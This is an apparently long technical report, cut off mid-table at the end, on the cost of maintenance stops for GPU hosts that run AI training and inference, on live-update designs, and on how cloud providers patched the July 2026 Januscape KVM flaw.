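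The design suits GPU guests fairly well because they already use passthrough for much of their work. With the right hardware, interrupts from the GPU can reach the guest without an exit. A training job that has been running for hours has probably touched most of the memory it needs. But one blocked virtual processor could still stall the job, for example if the training program writes a log to an emulated disk.

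The Caretaker also adds a security risk because it runs at the processor's highest privilege level and, under the proposal, the hypervisor program supplies its code. An attacker who took over that program could try to load malicious code and gain control of the host. Tatashin therefore suggests that the kernel check the Caretaker's digital signature before loading it. The provider could replace a faulty Caretaker while the guest is running, except during a live update.

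During the gap, the host's usual monitoring is off, so the Caretaker has to keep its own log of exits and delays. If a processor reports a serious hardware error, the Caretaker may be able to do no more than stop that processor safely. The new kernel must also take over the guest's clock without making it jump.

This approach is still at an early stage. In July 2026, Tatashin showed the other developers a prototype running in Simics, a hardware simulator. In October, *In-Kernel Caretaker for Orphaned VMs* (Tatashin, 2026) still presented the approach as a proposal.

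### What live update cannot patch

A finished live update could replace all of the host's main software, but most firmware would stay as it was.

| Layer | Can a kernel live patch fix it? | Could a finished live update fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Often, if the fix is small | Yes |
| Hypervisor program | No | Yes, since it restarts anyway |
| CPU microcode | No | Probably, as the new kernel boots |
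| Mainboard BIOS | No | No |
| Management controller | No | No, but it can often restart separately |
| Network card firmware | No | Usually not, though some cards accept live patches of their own |
| GPU and PCIe switch firmware | No | No |

Kexec skips the BIOS, so it cannot start a new BIOS version. New GPU firmware normally needs a reset or a power cycle, which live update is meant to avoid.

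Microcode updates are less certain. A kernel started through kexec should be able to load new microcode early in boot, as usual. With the Caretaker, though, the new kernel would skip the guest's processors, so they would keep the old microcode for longer.

Live update also does not clean a host that an attacker has broken into. The new kernel takes over memory and IOMMU tables from the old one, and the attacker could have changed them. If a provider suspects a break-in, a full restart is safer.

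Some engineers are trying to make firmware updates less disruptive. Around the end of 2019, Azure's engineers were working with hardware manufacturers to explore live patches for firmware. In *Extending Memory State Preservation Across Warm Reboots Using KHO/LUO/memfd*, Microsoft engineers T S M and Bhat (2026) try to keep guests' memory intact through a *warm reboot*, a full reboot that runs the firmware again without clearing the memory.

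The new kernel then has to find the preserved data without help from the old one, so the prototype stores a small pointer to the data in a known place. The firmware also uses some of the same memory while it starts up and may overwrite what the old kernel saved, a problem the prototype does not yet solve. One idea is to place KHO's reserved area in the memory the firmware uses, since the reserved area never holds preserved data.

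If this works, a provider could update the BIOS without erasing the guests' memory. But the proposal covers only memory. A reboot through the firmware would normally reset the GPUs too, so a training job would still have to restart from a checkpoint.

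## What a maintenance stop costs an AI developer

A developer loses time during a maintenance stop because its GPUs stand idle, and it loses more if it has to repeat work. Restarting a large training job takes several minutes, and all the job's GPUs stand idle in the meantime, even if only one host needs a patch. The total time lost therefore depends heavily on how many times the provider makes the job restart. Services that answer users' requests can usually avoid most of this loss because other copies of the model can take over.

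### Why one host stops the whole job

A pause on one host, such as during a live migration, holds up the whole training job. A stop is worse because the host's part of the job is lost. Developers usually split a large model across many GPUs, so the stopped host may have held layers that the rest of the job needs to continue.

The communication software makes it hard to swap in another host. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, sorts the GPUs into groups when the job starts and is designed for groups whose membership stays the same. To replace one host, a job typically has to take down all its groups and rebuild them.

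Some research systems let a job continue with fewer machines and add a replacement later. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Oobleck and Parcae, on 32 GPUs. Removing a machine took 57 seconds with Oobleck and 21 with Parcae. Adding one took more than 100 seconds with Oobleck and more than 200 with Parcae, because the new machine had to start from scratch while the others waited. Developers also divide a model in a way tuned to an exact number of GPUs, and a different division may run slowly or run out of memory. For most large jobs, they therefore stop the whole job, replace the host and restart from a checkpoint.

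### What a restart involves

Lao and colleagues obtained average restart times for jobs on 8,192 GPUs from one of the largest cloud providers, which already automates the process:

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The job's programs end and close their connections | 0.52 |
| Rescheduling | The scheduler removes the affected hosts and prepares replacements | 1.5 |
| Loading the checkpoint | The GPUs read the model and the optimizer's data from remote storage | 1.56 |
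| Connecting | NCCL builds its groups again | 1.09 |
| Warming up | The programs reserve GPU memory, compile code and start loading training data | 1.80 |
| Total | | 6.47 |

The last three stages, which make up the job's initialisation, take 4.45 minutes.

Larger jobs take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) measured restarts at Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes at the largest scale, even after a lot of work to shorten it.

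### The cost of one stop

A simple formula gives the cost in GPU-hours:

Cost = N × (R + L + D)

N is the number of GPUs in the job and R is the restart time. L is the time the job spent on unsaved work, which it has to repeat. D is the time the job waits for its hosts to come back, which is zero if spare hosts take their place.

Suppose a job on 8,192 GPUs has just saved a checkpoint and can move to spare hosts. L and D are zero, so the job loses 8,192 × 6.47 / 60, or about 883 GPU-hours. Lao and colleagues put the price of 16,000 GPUs on AWS at $1.44 million a day, or about $3.75 per GPU-hour. At that price, the stop costs about $3,300.

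Losing unsaved work can waste much more GPU time. If a job saves a checkpoint once an hour, a stop without warning comes on average 30 minutes after the last checkpoint, and the job has to repeat 4,096 GPU-hours of work. With enough notice, the job can save just before the stop and lose only the time spent saving. In one of Lao and colleagues' tests, saving a model with 39 billion parameters before restarting brought the overhead to about 400 seconds. That would fit within the 10-minute final warning on Google's newest GPU machines, with only about 200 seconds to spare.

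Advance notice of a stop saves less time for a job that checkpoints often. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) reports that a job on Meta's clusters saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, and each save pauses training for 50 milliseconds. A restart takes 6 minutes, and detecting a failure takes another minute. With the work lost since the last checkpoint, an unexpected failure takes about 9 minutes from the job on average, while a planned stop with a save just before it takes about 6.

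Without spare hosts, D is usually the largest part of the cost. *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a firmware upgrade at Meta takes one to two hours per host. If the 8,192-GPU job waits an hour for its hosts, the cost rises from 883 to 9,075 GPU-hours. Nebius took almost a day to upgrade the GPU firmware on its UK cluster, far longer than the few minutes a restart takes. The customer may also be paying for the idle GPUs. Google Cloud, for example, charges for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it.

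These losses are large in GPU-hours but small as a share of a long training run. One 66-minute stop takes up 0.05% of 90 days. A developer whose hosts all stop together once a quarter has little reason to object to the lost time itself. The losses become serious when stops are frequent, uncoordinated or very long.

### One big stop or many small ones

Operators of ordinary web services usually patch a few servers at a time. Ding and colleagues describe how Meta does this with racks of servers. While one rack gets its upgrades, a second runs the first rack's jobs, and a third is ready to take over jobs from servers that fail. The racks then swap roles. Small waves cause little disruption here because users can keep using the service and Meta needs only a little spare capacity.

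Each wave of host patching restarts the whole of a synchronous training job. If the provider patches every host at once, the job loses N × (R + D). If it patches them in W equal waves and has enough spare hosts for each wave, the job loses N × W × R. The table compares the two losses for the job with 8,192 GPUs on 1,024 hosts, assuming that patching takes an hour and that the job saves a checkpoint just before every stop.

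| Method | Spare hosts needed | Restarts | Total time stopped | GPU-hours lost by the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosts at once | 0 | 1 | 66 minutes | 9,075 |
| 4 waves | 256 | 4 | 26 minutes | 3,533 |
| 16 waves | 64 | 16 | 1.7 hours | 14,134 |
| 64 waves | 16 | 64 | 6.9 hours | 56,536 |
| One host at a time | 1 | 1,024 | 110 hours | 904,571 |

Waves are better for the job than one stop only if W is less than 1 + D/R. The limit is 10 waves for a one-hour patch and 19 for a two-hour patch. If the patch takes only 10 minutes, even three waves are worse than one stop.

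The four-wave plan ties up 2,048 spare GPUs for four hours, or 8,192 GPU-hours, which is exactly as much as the job would lose by waiting an hour for all its hosts. The waves move the lost GPU-hours from the job to the spare hosts and add three more restarts. They save money only if the spare hosts would otherwise have been idle.

Patching in waves without spare hosts is the worst option, because the job has to wait for each wave to finish. Four waves would stop it for a total of nearly four and a half hours.

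Patching adds at most W restarts. It can add fewer if a host fails during the patching period, because the job has to restart anyway and the operator can use that restart to move it off the next group of unpatched hosts.

The calculation also assumes that the patch works, which an operator would want to test on a few hosts outside the job first.

### What Meta's training jobs experienced

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, or nearly nine times a day. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, some for maintenance such as firmware upgrades and others to change the job's settings or data. Another 32 came from unplanned maintenance on individual hosts. Meta grouped these with suspected hardware problems, so many were probably repairs rather than patches.

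Meta also wrote that automated maintenance, such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, caused at least one interruption a day. This seems to conflict with the count of 47 planned interruptions in 54 days, which is less than one a day and includes some that were not maintenance. Adding the unplanned maintenance brings the total to 79, or about 1.5 a day, so Meta's daily figure may cover both kinds.

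If each of the 79 restarts had taken 6.47 minutes, the job would have lost 8.5 hours, or 0.7% of the 54 days, plus any repeated work. Restarts on 16,000 GPUs may have taken longer, but maintenance was still a much smaller problem than failures. Even with all 466 interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the time training.

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Host maintenance caused 42 of its 678 unexpected interruptions, or 6.2%, and the job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. Meta may therefore have wasted a smaller share of time than it did with Llama 3, although it used twice as many GPUs.

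### How Meta maintains its own AI hosts

Meta ran these jobs on its own hosts, so maintenance stops affect developers that own their hosts as well as those that rent from a cloud provider. Owning the hosts does let Meta plan maintenance and training together.

Meta (2024) described how it maintains its AI clusters using *maintenance trains*. Meta takes a small group of servers out of use, applies all the upgrades that are due, puts the servers back and moves on to the next group. Each train has to reach all the servers within a guaranteed time, although a slow upgrade may take several rounds. Meta can also run an emergency train for urgent problems.

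Meta calls the share of servers it takes out at one time a *maintenance domain*. Choosing its size is much like choosing the number of waves. Larger domains interrupt jobs less often, but Meta must keep more capacity in reserve. Because interruptions are so disruptive to AI jobs, Meta worked out the best size for its AI clusters with the teams that use them. It also has an agreement with the services on these hosts that lets the services avoid interruptions where possible.

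Meta considered upgrading whole clusters at once, as Google recommends to customers with large training jobs, but judged it too risky and impractical for its large, varied fleet. Its clusters run thousands of training jobs a day, some on a single GPU for a few minutes and others on thousands of hosts. Some of these jobs are urgent and can't wait for a whole cluster to come back online. Stopping the whole cluster at once makes more sense when it runs one big job.

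During a rolling upgrade, hosts running the same job may have different kernels or firmware for a while. Meta tests these combinations and keeps the software inside the job, including NVIDIA's CUDA library, the same on every host.

*PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance system for Meta's whole fleet of millions of servers. The system's targets include installing a new operating system everywhere within 45 days and new firmware within 90 days. Meta reduced the capacity it reserves for maintenance by about 15% in one quarter of 2025, partly by spreading hardware evenly across the groups of servers it takes down together.

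Better scheduling can help too. Meta's scheduler used to reserve the worst-case time for every upgrade, which left 60–80% of the planned time unused. In a trial on firmware upgrades, Ding and colleagues predicted how long each one would take, and Meta completed 41% more of them.

### Standby hosts and faster checkpoints

Developers already prepare for hardware failures, and much of this preparation also helps with maintenance. Many keep standby hosts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 60 hosts, with four more in reserve. When a host failed, the team swapped in a reserve host and restarted the job from its latest checkpoint. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba reserves 6% of the GPUs in each section of its training network.

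*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes standby hosts that pass a health check, download the job's software and then sleep at low power until the job needs them. ByteDance estimates from past failures how many hosts might fail at once and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. Since hosts rarely fail together, a job on 1,024 hosts needs only four standbys.

Four standby hosts are enough to cover failures but far too few for quick patching. Patching 1,024 hosts four at a time takes 256 waves, and at 6.47 minutes per restart, the job would be down for more than 27 hours. With standbys equal to 6% of the job's hosts, patching would take about 17 waves and the job would be down for less than two hours.

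On newer systems, where a whole rack of GPUs shares one NVLink network, a standby may have to be in the same rack as the host it replaces. Quirk and colleagues calculated that the best option for Meta's racks of 72 GPUs was to keep 8 GPUs in each rack as spares, even though this leaves 11% of the GPUs idle. It gave about 2% more useful output than keeping only whole racks as spares, partly because the working GPUs could use the power that the spares did not need. The same spares could be used during maintenance, but the rack would then have fewer left for failures.

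Developers can also make checkpoints faster. ByteDance's system saves each GPU's share of the model and optimizer data in the memory of its own host and a second host, using the network when it would otherwise be idle. The job can then save very often without slowing down, and after a failure it doesn't have to read everything from remote storage. ByteDance chooses the second host so that both hosts are unlikely to leave the job at the same time.

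Checkpoint copies held in memory are lost if all the hosts reboot at once. Before a maintenance stop for the whole cluster, the job has to write a checkpoint to remote storage, or to local disks if the provider keeps their contents. GPU process checkpointing, which saves a running program along with its GPU memory, has the same limitation.

Another of ByteDance's methods could reduce the number of extra stops needed for patching. Its system waits to make non-urgent changes to the training software until a failure stops the job. If nothing has failed after 24 hours, by default, it stops the job to make them. A provider could handle host patches in the same way. The Llama 3 job stopped often enough to give a provider several opportunities a day. But the customer would have to tell the provider when the job had stopped, and the provider would need spare hosts that already had the patch.

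### Replacing hosts while training continues

TrainMover, the system that Lao and colleagues built at Harvard and Alibaba, prepares the new host before the old one leaves. It changes the training software, so it doesn't need the hypervisor to read the GPU's state. A planned replacement works like this:

1. **Warm-up.** The new host runs a practice training step by itself. Whenever it would normally wait for data from other hosts, TrainMover supplies data recorded at the start of the job. This makes the new host load its software, reserve memory and compile code.
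2. **Connection.** The new host and the remaining hosts agree on how they will communicate, and set up everything that doesn't require extra GPU memory. Training continues on the old host.
3. **Switch.** At the end of a training step, the job pauses. The old host sends its current data directly to the new one, and the hosts that communicated with the old host connect to the new one. Training then resumes.

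In tests on jobs using 32 to 1,024 GPUs, TrainMover always kept the training pause for planned replacements under 20 seconds. The largest job trained a model with 5.12 trillion parameters. With a standby host ready, recovering from an unexpected failure took less than 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took up to nearly 300 seconds at 1,024 GPUs, not counting the time to stop the job and find new hosts.

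Replacing several hosts at once hardly increases the downtime, because each old host sends its data to its own replacement. In tests on 32 GPUs, replacing between 4% and 33% of the GPUs at once stopped the job for at most 6.15 seconds.

Pauses this short greatly reduce the time a job loses to patching in waves. A job on 128 hosts that moved one host at a time, with a 20-second pause for each, would lose 43 minutes. If it moved 16 at a time, it would lose less than three. That is close to the result for live migration in the earlier example with 12.8-second pauses. TrainMover also already works with current GPUs. The drawback for a cloud provider is that the customer has to install it, as changes to NCCL and to two widely used training tools, PyTorch and Megatron-LM. It also still needs spare hosts.

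Lao and colleagues project that TrainMover would save 1.4 million GPU-hours a week for jobs on 64,000 GPUs and reduce waste by 55% compared with the best alternative. They assume that the pause would be as short as it was with 1,024 GPUs. This is plausible because most hosts do not have to change anything when one is replaced, but nobody has tested it at that scale. They also use Meta's failure rates and assume about nine unexpected interruptions for every planned one, as in the Llama 3 record, so most of the projected savings would come from handling failures rather than maintenance.

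Salpekar and colleagues instead divided a job on about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When one replica stopped, the other 11 continued. The stopped replica later copied the current model from the others and rejoined.

At this scale, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes. With restarts of 10 minutes, an ordinary job would spend only 44% of its time training. The team calculates that its system would raise this to 80%, because all the replicas would wait for only about three minutes per failure. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when a replica left and another 100 seconds when it came back. The three-minute estimate seems to assume that two problems found during the test are fixed, but the team had not yet checked the fixes at full scale.

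An operator could patch such a job one replica at a time without spare hosts. This would not save GPU time compared with one stop for the whole job, since every host still needs the same maintenance. Twelve three-minute stalls would also add 36 minutes of waiting. But training would continue throughout, and the operator could check that the patch works on one replica before installing it on the next.

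### Why inference is easier to interrupt

A service that runs a trained model usually has several replicas, so it can keep answering users while one is down. Before the maintenance, the operator can *drain* a replica, which means the service stops sending it new requests and lets it finish those it has started. After the provider has worked on the host, the replica reloads the model and returns to service. With enough notice, users shouldn't lose any requests.

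Draining works only if the other replicas can handle the extra traffic. If ten replicas are each running at 80% of capacity, draining one raises the load on the others to 89%. With only four replicas, the load on the other three would rise to 107%, so the service would have to make users wait or turn some away. The operator could start an extra replica first, but this requires spare GPUs. The operator could also schedule the maintenance for a quiet time of day, if the provider allows.

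Suppose that 8,192 GPUs run 1,024 replicas of a model, each on its own host, and that restarting a replica takes as long as restarting the training job. Patching all the hosts uses about 9,075 GPU-hours, regardless of the number of waves. Smaller waves need less spare capacity at any one time, whereas patching every host at once would shut down the service for over an hour.

Maintenance can still be a regular chore. Google Cloud suggests its general GPU machines for real-time serving of models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and machines of this kind typically stop for maintenance about every two weeks. A service with ten replicas on separate machines would have to drain one every day or two. Software can do this automatically, and an hour's notice should be enough for most requests to finish.

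Very large models are harder to drain because one replica may need several hosts. If one host stops, the whole replica stops, so it makes sense to patch all its hosts together. Long-running requests are another problem. If the provider stops the host before a request finishes, another replica has to restart the request from the beginning, unless the service has saved the intermediate data elsewhere.

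Inference services can handle frequent changes well. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's inference software, covers about 80 days of a service running on one cluster. Alibaba updated the software often, yet fewer than 0.01% of requests failed on nearly all days in the later part of this period. Host maintenance keeps GPUs out of use for longer than these software updates, but a service with enough spare capacity can also get through it without users noticing.

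## The Januscape flaw of July 2026 and the choice between migrating and rebooting

In July 2026, cloud providers around the world had to patch their hosts within days because of Januscape, a flaw that could let a guest break into its host. Most of the guests at risk were ordinary VMs without GPUs, the kind that live migration should suit best. Some small providers migrated every guest, but OVHcloud, a large French cloud company, judged live migration too slow for its fleet and rebooted most of its customers' VMs instead.

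### What the flaw allowed and when it became public

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a bug in KVM that went unnoticed for about 16 years. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* gives two conditions for an attack. The attacker needs administrator access inside a guest, which anyone who rents a cloud VM normally has. The host also has to offer *nested virtualization*, which lets a guest run VMs of its own. If both conditions were met, an attacker could crash the host or take over the host and every other guest on it.

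Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found the bug and reported it through kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for KVM flaws. According to *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) by Claranet, which manages servers for other businesses, Linux developers merged the fix on June 19 and released corrected versions of the stable kernels on July 4. Kim published the details on July 6, along with code that crashes a host. Kim had also broken out of a guest completely in a controlled test, but did not publish that code.

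Many providers could not install the fix on July 6 because their Linux supplier had not packaged it yet. IceHosting, a Dutch hosting company, received a patched kernel on the afternoon of July 7 (*Emergency maintenance critical Linux vulnerability*, 2026). On July 11, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) still listed the fixes for every Ubuntu release as pending. EGI's notice to a federation of research computing centres, *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), gave sites until the start of July 15 to patch, apply a workaround or switch off the affected services. Sites that did nothing risked suspension.

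### OVHcloud's five options

OVHcloud had tens of thousands of hosts to patch, running about a million VMs. According to Levrard (2026), in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*, the company received the alert early in the afternoon of July 7 and found that the published code crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. On the hosts for its virtual private servers (VPSs), which are small, cheap VMs, one crash would reboot several hundred customers' machines. OVHcloud also expected that someone would soon publish code for taking over a host.

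It considered five options:

| Option | Decision | OVHcloud's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for ready-made patched kernels | Rejected | Someone else would control the timing |
| Live-patch the hosts | Rejected | This would weaken the kernel's defences, might make hosts unstable and would only buy time |
| Turn off nested virtualization | Rejected | Customers might depend on it, and so did live migration |
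| Live-migrate the guests to patched hosts | Used for selected guests | Moving everyone would take months instead of days |
| Add the fix to its own kernels and reboot every host | Chosen | This would secure the whole fleet within days |

The objection to live patching is weaker for a provider that has prepared for it. Azure had been live-patching its hosts for years, but OVHcloud would first have had to allow live patches in its kernel configuration. If its kernels did not already include the feature, adding it would have required a new kernel and therefore a reboot.

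Turning off nested virtualization would probably have interrupted customers too. Arnold's instructions for Ubuntu begin by stopping all the VMs on the host, because KVM has to reload before the setting changes. Levrard does not explain why OVHcloud's live migration needed the feature. A likely reason is that a running guest relies on the processor features it had when it booted, so it cannot move to a host where one of them is turned off.

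### Why live migration was too slow

Levrard blames the time it takes to copy VMs from host to host. A rough calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose a provider has H hosts, of which E are empty and already patched. It fills the empty hosts with guests from E other hosts, reboots those into the new kernel and repeats the process. If each host has G guests and sends them one at a time, then:

Total time = (H / E) × (G × m + r)

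Here m is the time to move one guest and r is the time to reboot a host. A million guests on 30,000 hosts would average about 33 per host. The table uses an assumed reboot time of 10 minutes.

| Time to move one guest | 1% of hosts empty | 4% of hosts empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 47 days | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 3 days | 18 hours |

The 20-minute figure is the conservative one that Ling and colleagues used in their simulations of Google's hosts, and one minute is roughly what IceHosting reports. OVHcloud has not published its migration times or spare capacity. It could move several guests off a host at once, but they would share the host's network connection. The VPS hosts would be especially slow to empty. Moving 300 guests off a host one at a time, at 20 minutes each, would take more than four days.

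Even when live migration works well for each guest, a provider can still be unable to empty its fleet quickly if it lacks enough empty hosts or a fast way to move the guests' data. OVHcloud normally reboots hosts gradually as customers delete their VMs and migrates some of the remaining guests, so it has plenty of time. It had never tried to restart all of these hosts within days.

### Rebooting without asking customers

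OVHcloud's executive committee approved the reboots on the evening of July 7, and the first ones began the next morning. The company decided not to ask each customer for permission because it believed that agreeing on a time with everyone would leave most of its hosts vulnerable for weeks.

It first installed the patched kernel on the hosts without restarting them, so a host that an attacker crashed would restart with the fix. This was an easy precaution against the code that Kim had published, but it would not have stopped an attacker who took over a host without crashing it.

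The reboots started in Sydney, where OVHcloud has few hosts and where night falls during European office hours. The first Sydney region was finished by early afternoon Paris time, and the first European wave began at 18:30. Teams then worked around the clock, handing over from one time zone to the next. They began with the VPS hosts, partly because VPS customers were more likely to try the published code on their own machines. For the larger VMs in its Public Cloud, OVHcloud rebooted hosts in the smaller regions first.

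If too many hosts in a wave were down at the same time, the software started no more reboots until technicians had caught up. The limit was 15 failed hosts in the three densest regions and 5 elsewhere. A wave also stopped at six in the morning, or whenever local data centre staff asked.

On the first night, about 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts failed to restart on their own because of bad memory modules, BIOS settings or inactive network ports. In the US, technicians had to remove the mainboard battery from several hosts and drain the remaining power before those hosts would start.

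That is a failure rate of 0.3–0.5%, but it matters for a training job that needs all its hosts. At the same rate, a job on 1,024 hosts would lose three to five in a full restart. ByteDance keeps four standby hosts for a job of that size, which might not be enough. GPU servers also have more parts that can fail, so their rate could be higher.

OVHcloud tried not to reboot two hosts at once if they held VMs from the same customer project, and it waited for one to return before starting the next. This protects a website that runs on several servers, but a large training job would need all its hosts to restart together.

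### What went wrong

During the first European wave, some VMs stayed off after their hosts restarted because two VM management programs conflicted. One was shutting guests down without notifying the other. OVHcloud found the cause on the second day and disabled the program responsible before later reboots.

A more serious problem appeared that evening, when OVHcloud's monitoring found corrupted data on several VMs in three clusters. The hosts had probably stopped the guests in the middle of disk writes. OVHcloud then gave guests 60 seconds to shut down before forcing them to stop. That is enough time for most databases to finish a write, but a large training job may need longer to save a checkpoint to remote storage.

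The reboots also overloaded the software that controls the cloud. In Paris, two of its services were waiting for each other, which caused errors for about two hours and delayed the work there. At a Canadian site, requests rose to ten times the usual peak.

Many customers received no warning. At first, OVHcloud didn't publish a status page because it didn't want to reveal which regions were still vulnerable. It also didn't send mass emails in its largest regions because it feared getting too many support requests, so almost 90,000 customers in one of those regions received no message. On the third day, it added a status page for its Public Cloud and a banner that affected customers saw when they logged in.

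OVHcloud finished patching all its hosts on day 11, so the last ones stayed vulnerable for well over a week after the code became public. This was despite the company accepting widespread interruptions to patch faster.

### Which guests OVHcloud chose to migrate

OVHcloud kept live migration for guests that would cause trouble if rebooted. Some ran internal services that the reboot software depended on, so stopping them could have blocked the campaign. Others belonged to its managed database service. On July 9 the company was live-migrating more than 4,300 database VMs, taking care to have no more than one machine down at a time. It updated the hosts beneath these services as late as possible. Near the end, it also migrated some of the remaining guests to spare their owners another maintenance window.

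Live migration capacity was limited, so OVHcloud rationed it even among guests that could move. Most VMs rebooted, as a guest with a passed-through GPU would have done. OVHcloud could make exceptions for its databases, but a provider could not do the same for an AI developer's GPU guests, however expensive a stop would be.

### Providers that migrated everyone

IceHosting started patching its three clusters at 17:45 on July 7, an hour after its supplier released the fix, and finished at 23:00. That was 29 hours after Kim published the code. Each migration took about a minute, and most VMs paused for only 100 to 200 milliseconds in total.

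While Claranet waited for packages for Proxmox, the virtualization software its clusters run, it turned off nested virtualization wherever customers didn't strictly need it. Once the packages arrived, it emptied, updated and restarted the hosts one by one, with no downtime for the guests.

ServerPoint, a hosting company, also avoided downtime and left nested virtualization on. It credits its storage system in *Our ColossusCloud VPS platform is patched against Januscape*. The system keeps guests' disks on a network of storage servers instead of inside each host, so a migration copies only the guest's memory. This may be a large part of why small providers could migrate all their guests, although none of the three has published the number of hosts it patched.

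Updates were disruptive at some small providers too, and some providers chose to reboot. Cyso Cloud's *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* (2026) describes a decision much like OVHcloud's. The company could have reduced disruption by spreading out the work, but it chose to reboot most customers' VMs briefly and patch the flaw on July 7. At FreakHosting (2026), another hosting company, some outages lasted up to two hours. It also updated its hosts' firmware during the maintenance, a sensible way to avoid a later outage. Nexcess' *Januscape Vulnerability (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) shows a slower response, with patching still under way on July 13.

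RackNerd reports in *Proactive KVM VPS Security Maintenance (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) that it applied live mitigations to most of its hosts and rebooted the few where it could not confirm that the mitigations had worked. It expected these reboots to take less than 10 minutes, and it finished on the evening of July 8. RackNerd doesn't specify what the live mitigations were, but its experience shows that a provider relying on them needs a way to check each host and a plan for hosts that fail the check.

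These accounts come from the providers, and a company whose migrations went badly has less reason to write about them. They are still good evidence that a fast response without reboots was possible on some fleets.

### Google, AWS and Microsoft

Google used live patches instead of migrating or rebooting its guests. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), on July 6 it was installing the patches on all the hosts of Compute Engine, its VM service, with no downtime for customers. It had seen no sign that anyone had used the flaw to attack its customers.

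The fix made this easier because it adds a single check to one function, which suits live patching, as the University of Michigan explains. Google also almost certainly had time to prepare, since Kim reported the flaw through Google's own programme, whereas OVHcloud heard about it the day after the code came out.

AWS does not appear to have published a bulletin about the hosts of EC2, its VM service. AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) covers Amazon Linux, the operating system it offers to customers, and dates the first fixed kernels to July 20. That date does not show when AWS patched its own hosts. Amazon's engineers knew this part of KVM well, and two of them had reported an earlier memory bug in the same code in March, according to Obenour (2026) in *Re*.

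Microsoft's *KVM* (2026) likewise covers only a Linux product, Azure Linux 3.0, which the company was still investigating in early July. Azure's hosts run Hyper-V, so a KVM bug should not affect them.

No provider seems to have published a statement about its GPU hosts. Google applied live patches to "all managed Compute Engine host servers", which should include those with GPUs. If so, Google fixed its GPU hosts without stopping any training jobs, and the lack of live migration for GPU VMs made no difference.

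Many other GPU hosts were probably never at risk from Januscape. The bug affects only hosts with Intel or AMD processors, and NVIDIA's GB200 systems use Arm processors. Arnold adds that customers are safe if their cloud doesn't allow nested virtualization. InfoQ (2026) reports that when AWS introduced nested virtualization earlier in 2026, it supported only the C8i, M8i and R8i machine types. None of these has a GPU. GPU clouds that run KVM on Intel or AMD hosts and offer nested virtualization would have needed the fix. Without live patching, they would have had to stop their guests to install it.

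### Zapscape and the flaws that followed

OVHcloud expected to need its emergency procedure again, and a similar flaw appeared within weeks. Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), also found by Kim, is in the same part of KVM and puts the same kind of host at risk. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim demonstrated running commands on the host with full administrator rights.

Google live-patched its hosts against Zapscape without reboots, as it had for Januscape. It had patched all the affected Intel and AMD hosts by the time it published its bulletin on August 7. Providers without live patching faced another restart. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, written for hosting companies that use its management software, recommends patching and rebooting affected hosts as a priority. OVHcloud does not appear to have published an account of its response.

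Linux developers merged the Zapscape fix on July 21, days after OVHcloud finished its Januscape campaign. The kernels OVHcloud had just installed on tens of thousands of hosts almost certainly lacked the new fix.

Claranet points out that a May fix for a KVM bug related to Januscape did not protect hosts against Januscape itself. In November, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* described another flaw involving nested virtualization, this time only on AMD hosts. Fixed kernels existed by November 21, but the stable releases of Debian, another widely used version of Linux, did not yet include the fix. In the meantime, administrators could protect hosts by changing a setting.

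That makes four such flaws in about seven months. A provider that stopped its GPU machines for each one would have interrupted them about twice as often as Google's 90-day schedule normally does. More such flaws may follow. Krell, a security consultant quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, expects AI tools to find many more bugs of this age over the next 12 to 18 months, because they make it much easier to search old code that few people have reviewed.

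## Whether AI hosts are patched later, and what that exposes

Restarting a host interrupts the work running on its GPU guests, so providers and customers have a reason to put off patches. Providers' own rules let routine fixes wait for weeks or months on GPU hosts, but there is much less evidence of delay for urgent ones. Testers found a lot of outdated software on GPU clouds in 2026, but most of it could have been updated without restarting a host.

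### How a costly stop could delay a patch

A training job loses about as much time to a stop whether the provider installs one fix or ten, so it makes sense to save fixes up. Customers who can choose a date have a reason to pick the latest one. A developer in the middle of a training run may want the provider to wait until the run ends. If the provider has few spare GPUs, the job can't move to other hosts, which makes each stop longer and gives the developer more reason to object. Some hosts also fail to come back after a restart, so an operator may prefer to leave a working cluster alone.

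A simple model shows how much these delays could matter. Suppose a provider takes P days to prepare a fix, waits F days for one of the reasons above, and then takes R days to install the fix on all its hosts. If it works through the hosts in many even waves, the average host gets the fix halfway through the rollout:

Mean exposure = P + F + R/2

With one day to prepare, no deferral and a ten-day rollout, hosts wait a mean of 6 days to be patched. A 35-day deferral raises the mean to 41 days. These inputs are illustrative, although OVHcloud's emergency campaign against Januscape came close to the first case.

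The table applies the same method to other delays. It assumes one day of preparation in every case, and a ten-day rollout when the provider patches in waves.

| What the provider does | Mean exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
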